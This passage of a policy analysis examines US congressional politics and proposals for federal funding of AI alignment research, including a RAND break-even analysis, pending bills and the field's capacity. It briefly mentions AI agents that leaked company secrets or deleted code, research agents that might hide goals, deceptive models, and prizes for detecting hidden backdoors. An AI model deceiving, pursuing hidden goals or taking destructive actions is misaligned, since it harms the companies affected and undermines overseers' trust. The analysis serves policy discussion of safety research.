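| Greg Casar | chair, Congressional Progressive Caucus | a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | No |
| Ted Cruz | Senate Republican, outgoing Commerce chair | agreement between the parties on catastrophic risk | No |

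A "no" means only that research was missing from the priorities these sources describe. Cantwell's standards, for instance, would probably require a lot of research into testing. The Associated Press lists "monitoring and research" among the first steps Senate Democrats are considering.

Lofgren is the most promising of the seven. Her committee oversees NSF and NIST, and she hopes to pass two AI bills it has already approved, one for shared research computing and one to establish the testing centre in law. If they don't pass in this Congress, she wants to try again in 2027. George Whitesides, a California Democrat on the same committee, has criticised the damage to American science and is one of three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety. The caucus cannot approve bills, but it has more than two dozen members from both parties, and a research bill would suit it well.

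None of the seven leads an appropriations committee. Cantwell or Lofgren can authorize an alignment programme, but the appropriators decide whether it gets any money. Advocates who spend all their time with the best-known AI politicians could get a good law passed without any money to carry it out.

### A quarrel over a new committee

In November, Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to create a select committee on AI, and withheld his endorsement while he waited for their answers. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint committee of both chambers. Kasanmascheff writes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Van Hollen would have let existing committees continue with their urgent bills while the joint committee developed longer-term proposals.

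Senators with committees of their own were less keen. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics". Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee, but some future chairs have since lobbied against one. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, has not said what he will do.

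The chairs have an interest in keeping their power, but their argument also has some merit. A new panel would need time to hire staff, find rooms and adopt rules, and this Congress lasts only two years. Select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, so the existing committees might have to repeat the panel's work.

For alignment research, the main attraction of an AI committee is expertise. The research spans NSF, NIST, DARPA and possibly the Energy Department, and different committees oversee these agencies. If an AI committee lasted, it could build a trained staff, as the space committees of 1958 did. A temporary panel that mainly held televised hearings with chief executives would help much less.

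### Two forecasts

The day after the election, Hashim predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He argued that Democrats needed only four Republican senators, that defeated Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump, and that AI companies would soften their opposition in case a Democrat won the presidency in 2028. He thought Trump might even sign it, because Trump hates losing.

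National Law Review expects slower progress because vetoes, the 60-vote rule and disagreements among Democrats could keep many proposals from becoming law before the 2028 election. It gives proposals on children's online safety and chip exports the best chances because both issues already have bipartisan support.

Hashim's timetable seems optimistic. Democrats won Congress but still have no agreed proposal on AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes some who want moratoriums, others who want audits, and others who would begin with the disclosure rules that some states already have. It quotes a party insider: "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Trump has written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". The incidents in September did not change his mind, though a serious accident could.

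He is probably right that some AI law is more likely than it was in October. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, also sees "real dealmaking potential". But these forecasts matter less for research than for regulation, because Congress has to pass spending bills whether or not it passes an AI law. Gridlock over regulation might even help research funding a little, because members who promised voters action on AI will want something to show in 2028, and money for research and testing may be all they can get Trump to sign.

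### Would a push for a pause help?

The most prominent demand on Congress is to halt the development of advanced AI. Casar endorsed a colleague's call to make a pause the top agenda item for the first day. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign with a budget of at least $1 million to stop all development of the most advanced models. The group modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

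A pause could be very good for alignment research. Researchers would have time to study existing models before more capable ones replaced them. Politicians would also have to decide when companies could resume, and any sensible answer would depend on progress in alignment. Even if the campaign for a pause failed, senators who reject a ban but want to do something might see grants as a moderate alternative. Many alignment researchers would welcome the campaign for its own sake.

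But the campaign could crowd out research. Congress has limited time, and Sanders or Casar may see a grant programme as a way for colleagues to avoid the harder vote. Republicans might come to see alignment grants as the first step towards a shutdown. Trump would almost certainly veto a pause, and any research money in the same bill would be lost.

The risk to alignment funding is much smaller if it and a pause are in separate bills. The testing centre's funding stalled in 2026 because of the pre-emption clause attached to it. Supporters of a pause can argue for it in its own bill while appropriators add alignment grants to the science or defence budget. Some people may want both, but they would not need the same 60 senators to vote for both.

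## Proposals for a far larger federal programme

In March 2026 RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, examined the case for a $10 billion national investment in making AI trustworthy, safe and secure. An alignment programme of $100 million a year would take a century to spend that much. Fortune (2025) put all federal spending on AI research at well under $4 billion a year, so even if the government spread the $10 billion over five years, it would raise that total by more than half.

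### What $10 billion would have to achieve

RAND used break-even analysis and tried it with a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to a summary on a discussion site, Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). A break-even analysis works out how much good a programme would have to do to repay its cost and leaves readers to judge whether that is realistic, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit study predicts how much good the programme will do. The method suits alignment research because nobody can forecast the research's results. An earlier RAND report, published in October 2025, applied similar reasoning to other ways of preventing or responding to AI accidents.

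The calculation starts with the harm AI would do without the programme. An analyst multiplies the probability of each kind of accident by its cost and adds up the results to get the expected loss. Dividing the programme's cost by the expected loss gives the share of the harm that the programme has to prevent to break even. If the research would bring other benefits, such as businesses adopting AI sooner because they trust it, the analyst first subtracts their value from the programme's cost.

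The accidents could be fairly ordinary. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), describes AI agents that have leaked companies' secrets or deleted their code. Jackson cites scenarios in which a single incident costs millions to billions of dollars, and thinks such accidents will keep happening however careful people are. At the other extreme, an accident could kill everyone. The federal government generally values a life at $10 million when it writes safety rules, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), so a $10 billion programme would repay its cost if it saved 1,000 lives.

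The table works through four cases for the United States, with a population of 340 million. The numbers are illustrations, not RAND's estimates.

| Harm without the programme, over ten years | Expected loss | Share the programme must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 accidents a year at $100 million each | $20 billion | 50% |
| 20 accidents a year at $1 billion each | $200 billion | 5% |
| A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone | $34 trillion | 0.03% |
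| A one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone | $3.4 billion | cannot break even |

In the third case, the programme would only have to lower the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9997 per cent to justify spending $10 billion. That sum will therefore seem cheap to anyone who takes a 1 per cent risk seriously, but probably excessive to anyone who expects only the accidents in the first row.

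The economist Charles Jones has used similar reasoning to justify far larger sums. Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the same $10 million, which makes escaping a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. American output is about $86,000 a person. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 per cent of that output, and Jones uses a round 5 per cent. He then builds a fuller model, in which spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he tries, even if future generations count for nothing. That would be about $290 billion a year, so $10 billion spread over a decade would be about 0.3 per cent of it. (Jones is now on leave from Stanford at Anthropic, as Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* discloses, but he wrote the paper before he went there.)

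The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much. The result depends equally on the size of the risk and on how much of it research can remove, but the second assumption matters most because there is less evidence for it. People can use arguments and accident records to estimate the risk, but they have very little to go on when estimating the effect of research money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* admits that science advocates can't answer basic questions about what federal research spending produces, how soon, and compared with what alternative. Those questions are even harder to answer for alignment, because a method may appear to work until models become capable enough to defeat it.

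The programme could also raise the risk of extinction if some of the money went to methods that made AI more capable without making it safer. An increase from 1 per cent to 1.0003 per cent would do as much harm as the good the programme needed to do. Nobody could measure an increase or decrease that small.

A programme can also pass a break-even test and still be a poor choice, because the test compares it only with doing nothing. Jackson argues that lasting success with AI depends less on how companies develop models than on how people deploy them and recover when something goes wrong. For the accidents in the first two rows, backups and emergency plans might prevent more damage per dollar than alignment research would, but they would be of little use in the third.

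### What Congress has in front of it

No bill in Congress proposes anything near $10 billion for alignment. The next largest proposal also comes from a think tank. The New Lines Institute (2026) wants federal agencies to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules. It hopes such systems could guarantee their performance where safety is critical. The testing centre would develop new ways to evaluate them. At $300 million a year this would be a serious programme, but it relies on one method. If the leading companies keep building ordinary language models, guarantees for a different kind of system won't make those models safer.

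The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* proposes $100 million a year for the testing centre, the largest sum in legislation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That is more than the $84 million that the Institute for Progress estimated for a full version of the centre, but the draft would also give the centre many more duties, such as collecting reports of serious incidents from developers and licensing private auditors to inspect them. Research on the risks of advanced AI is one of 27 listed duties, which also include the labelling of AI-generated content and a list of occupations that people should train for. The draft does define interpretability in a way that alignment researchers would recognise, including the ability to find the causes of deceptive behaviour.

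A less noticed clause on fees might matter more than the $100 million. It would let the centre charge fees to the auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to the cost of its work, and spend the money without a further appropriation. The $100 million is only an authorization, so appropriators could provide just a tenth of it, but the fees would not depend on their decision. However, the fees would pay for testing and auditing rather than grants, and the whole arrangement would end three years after the bill became law.

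Two smaller bills deal more directly with research. One, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), revives the research bill that stalled in 2024. It covers public data sets and "grand challenges" but has no section for alignment grants. Maria Cantwell, one of its sponsors, is likely to chair the committee that has to approve it, so a new version could move quickly in 2027.

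H.R. 6402, on research grants for safe AI, is the bill closest to an alignment grant programme. According to congress.wiki, the National Academy of Sciences would first write guiding principles for AI research and then, within a year of the bill's enactment, send Congress a plan for grants to develop safer models. The bill specifies no amount because the plan would include the budget, along with a timetable and a procedure for choosing the winners. If the bill were enacted in March 2027, the plan would be due by March 2028, and the first money would probably come in fiscal 2029, five years after NSF last invited proposals for its own safety programme.

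| Proposal | Who is behind it | Money | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in trustworthy, safe and secure AI | Examined by RAND | $10 billion | Policy analysis, March 2026 |
| Neuro-symbolic research | New Lines Institute | $1.5 billion over five years | Recommendation, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Trahan | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
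| Future of AI Innovation Act | Young, Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper | No separate alignment fund | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee, February 2026 |
| H.R. 6402 | Kevin Kiley of California | The Academy would propose a sum | Introduced December 2025 |

Like Obernolte's smaller bill for the centre, the last two will expire if this Congress doesn't pass them.

### How much the field could spend

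Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can spend well, given its people, equipment and good ideas. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* puts worldwide spending on AI safety at just over $100 million in 2024. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. The figure is two years old and second-hand, and companies' safety spending is hard to separate from their product spending, since making a chatbot follow instructions serves both.

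The $100 million figure gives a rough idea of how small the field was. If each researcher cost $350,000 a year, the rate the Institute for Progress assumed for the testing centre, that sum would support fewer than 300 people. At $150,000, closer to the cost of a young academic, it would support almost 700. About 125 alignment researchers responded to AE Studio's survey from around the same time, which is consistent with a field of several hundred.

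A $10 billion programme spread evenly over ten years would provide $1 billion a year, enough for about 2,900 people at the higher rate. The field would have to grow to many times its 2024 size, with few experienced researchers to supervise the newcomers.

Unmet demand is greater than this suggests, at least for a programme of $100 million. Britain's Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications. Funding all 101 shortlisted projects at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £45 million, or $61 million. Funding every application at that average would have cost around $480 million, less than a twentieth of $10 billion. Some rejected applicants wanted more than the average and some good researchers never applied, but these figures suggest that the field could use $100 million a year fairly soon and $1 billion a year only after a lot of preparation.

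The supply of interested people seems to be growing. A fellowship in AI policy drew more than 3,700 applicants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Many applicants to any fellowship are unsuitable, and writing policy proposals is different work from finding out why a network deceives its users. Still, the figure suggests that people do want to work on AI safety.

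Spending on computing power can grow much faster than spending on people. A university can rent chips within weeks, and an experiment on a large model may cost more than the salary of the person who designed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged testing centre with its own high-security computers, partly because ordinary university networks are not secure enough for dangerous models. Such a facility could use much of a billion dollars and would serve hundreds of researchers at once.

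Access to the best models is harder to buy because the companies own them. Even with unlimited computing power, a researcher can study only the models that a company releases or agrees to share. AI Forge has dealt with this by persuading companies to take part. Congress could make access a condition of federal contracts, which would cost very little and might help some research topics more than another $100 million in grants.

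The speed of budget growth matters as well as the total. NIH ran into trouble after its budget grew by about 15 per cent a year for five years. The table shows how different growth rates would affect an alignment programme over ten years.

| First-year budget | Growth per year | Ten-year total | Budget in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 15% | $2.0 billion | $350 million |
| $100 million | 50% | $11.3 billion | $3.8 billion |
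| $490 million | 15% | $9.9 billion | $1.7 billion |

A programme that began at $100 million could spend more than $10 billion in a decade only if its budget grew by half every year, and its final budget would be close to half of NSF's. The programme in the first row would be far more manageable, but it would spend only about $670 million in its first five years, which is too slow for anyone who expects the dangerous period to arrive within that time.

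### Research by AI systems

These proposals assume that people do the research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that AI is already superhuman at many aspects of software development and that its abilities there double about every seven months. They see good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much that automation would speed up progress in AI capabilities. Much of alignment research is writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, so a small team using AI could do work that used to need a large one.

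This weakens the argument that the field has too few people. A laboratory with five good researchers and a large computing budget might put thousands of AI agents to work, and the money would go to computing instead of salaries. It also makes funding for training look less urgent, because a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will finish in about 2032, after more than eight further doublings if the trend continues.

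People would still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and checking could become the bottleneck. If only 1 per cent of the agents' results are useful, the figure AE Studio used, and a person needs half a day to check each one, finding one useful result takes 50 working days, or about $76,000 of a researcher's time at $350,000 a year. That is still cheap compared with a typical grant, but only if the checker recognises the useful result and doesn't mistake any of the other 99 for one. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, but there is no comparable check for the claim that a model has no hidden goals, and the agents doing the work might have hidden goals of their own.

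Automation probably raises the amount of money that alignment research can use, but it shifts the need from junior researchers to computers and experienced people to judge the work. A programme that Congress designs around five-year studentships could be well run and still be mostly wrong for the research of 2030. But if a programme trains nobody because AI is supposed to do the work, few people will be able to tell when the AI has done it badly.

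### New research or a new label

Advocates of a large programme think public money would bring in people and projects the field lacks. ARI, an advocacy group, points out that NIH money led to more biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. CNAS (2025), a defence think tank, expects companies to leave some kinds of AI research underfunded, even though American firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024.

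Sceptics expect much of the money to pay for work that would have happened anyway. Their best evidence is the relabelling of existing studies during the biodefence boom. The vocabulary of AI research makes relabelling even easier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, a study of NSF's grants, notes that terms such as "trustworthy AI" and "safe AI" have no precise definitions. An investment in "trustworthiness, safety and security" could legitimately cover fraud detection, medical software and protecting data centres from thieves. If work on the systems that most worry alignment researchers received only a fifth of the $10 billion, roughly its share of NSF's first awards of 2023, it would get $2 billion.

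Both sides have a point, and which is right depends a good deal on how officials write the call for proposals. If the call required applicants to explain how their work would help control a system more capable than its operators, it would exclude most relabelled projects, but also most of the professors who might lobby Congress to keep the programme.

Companies might also respond to a larger federal programme by cutting their own alignment spending and putting the savings into capability. ARI's example from medicine offers only limited reassurance. NIH mostly funds basic biology, and drug companies use the results to develop products, so public and private research complement each other. But AI companies do much of the same alignment research that a public programme would fund, and they might let the government pay for it instead.

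The harm to safety from faster AI development would probably be small. If companies moved $1 billion a year from alignment to capability, they would add less than 1 per cent to the $109.1 billion that American firms invested in 2024. The greater loss would be spending $1 billion of public money without producing any additional alignment research. Congress could reduce this risk by funding work that companies are least likely to pay for, such as attempts by outsiders to show that a popular model is deceptive.

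Fist and colleagues would rather influence how companies spend their own money. If automated research became dangerous enough, they would want the government to give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest projects to work that makes further automation safer. Moving 1 per cent of American firms' AI investment would provide about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what the $10 billion programme would spend each year over a decade. The companies also already have the models and computers. But the incentives would need rules and thresholds, which Congress has found much harder to agree on than spending, and the companies would still choose the researchers and decide what to publish.

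The last objection is that university grants arrive too late. In 2023, NSF took about ten months from its call for proposals to make its first safety awards, which was quick. A four-year grant then spans almost seven doublings at the rate Fist and colleagues describe, so the model a team planned to study may be obsolete before the team has hired anyone. But some alignment questions, such as how to supervise a system that has more knowledge than its supervisor, have already remained open through several generations of models.

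Matheny, RAND's president, recommended prizes to the House science committee in June 2023 as a quicker route than grant applications, along with large "moonshot" projects on trustworthy AI. Prizes also pay only for success, so they waste less money on relabelled work. They work best for problems with a clear test of success, such as detecting a backdoor that the organisers have hidden in a model. However, a small laboratory may not be able to afford to compete without a grant.
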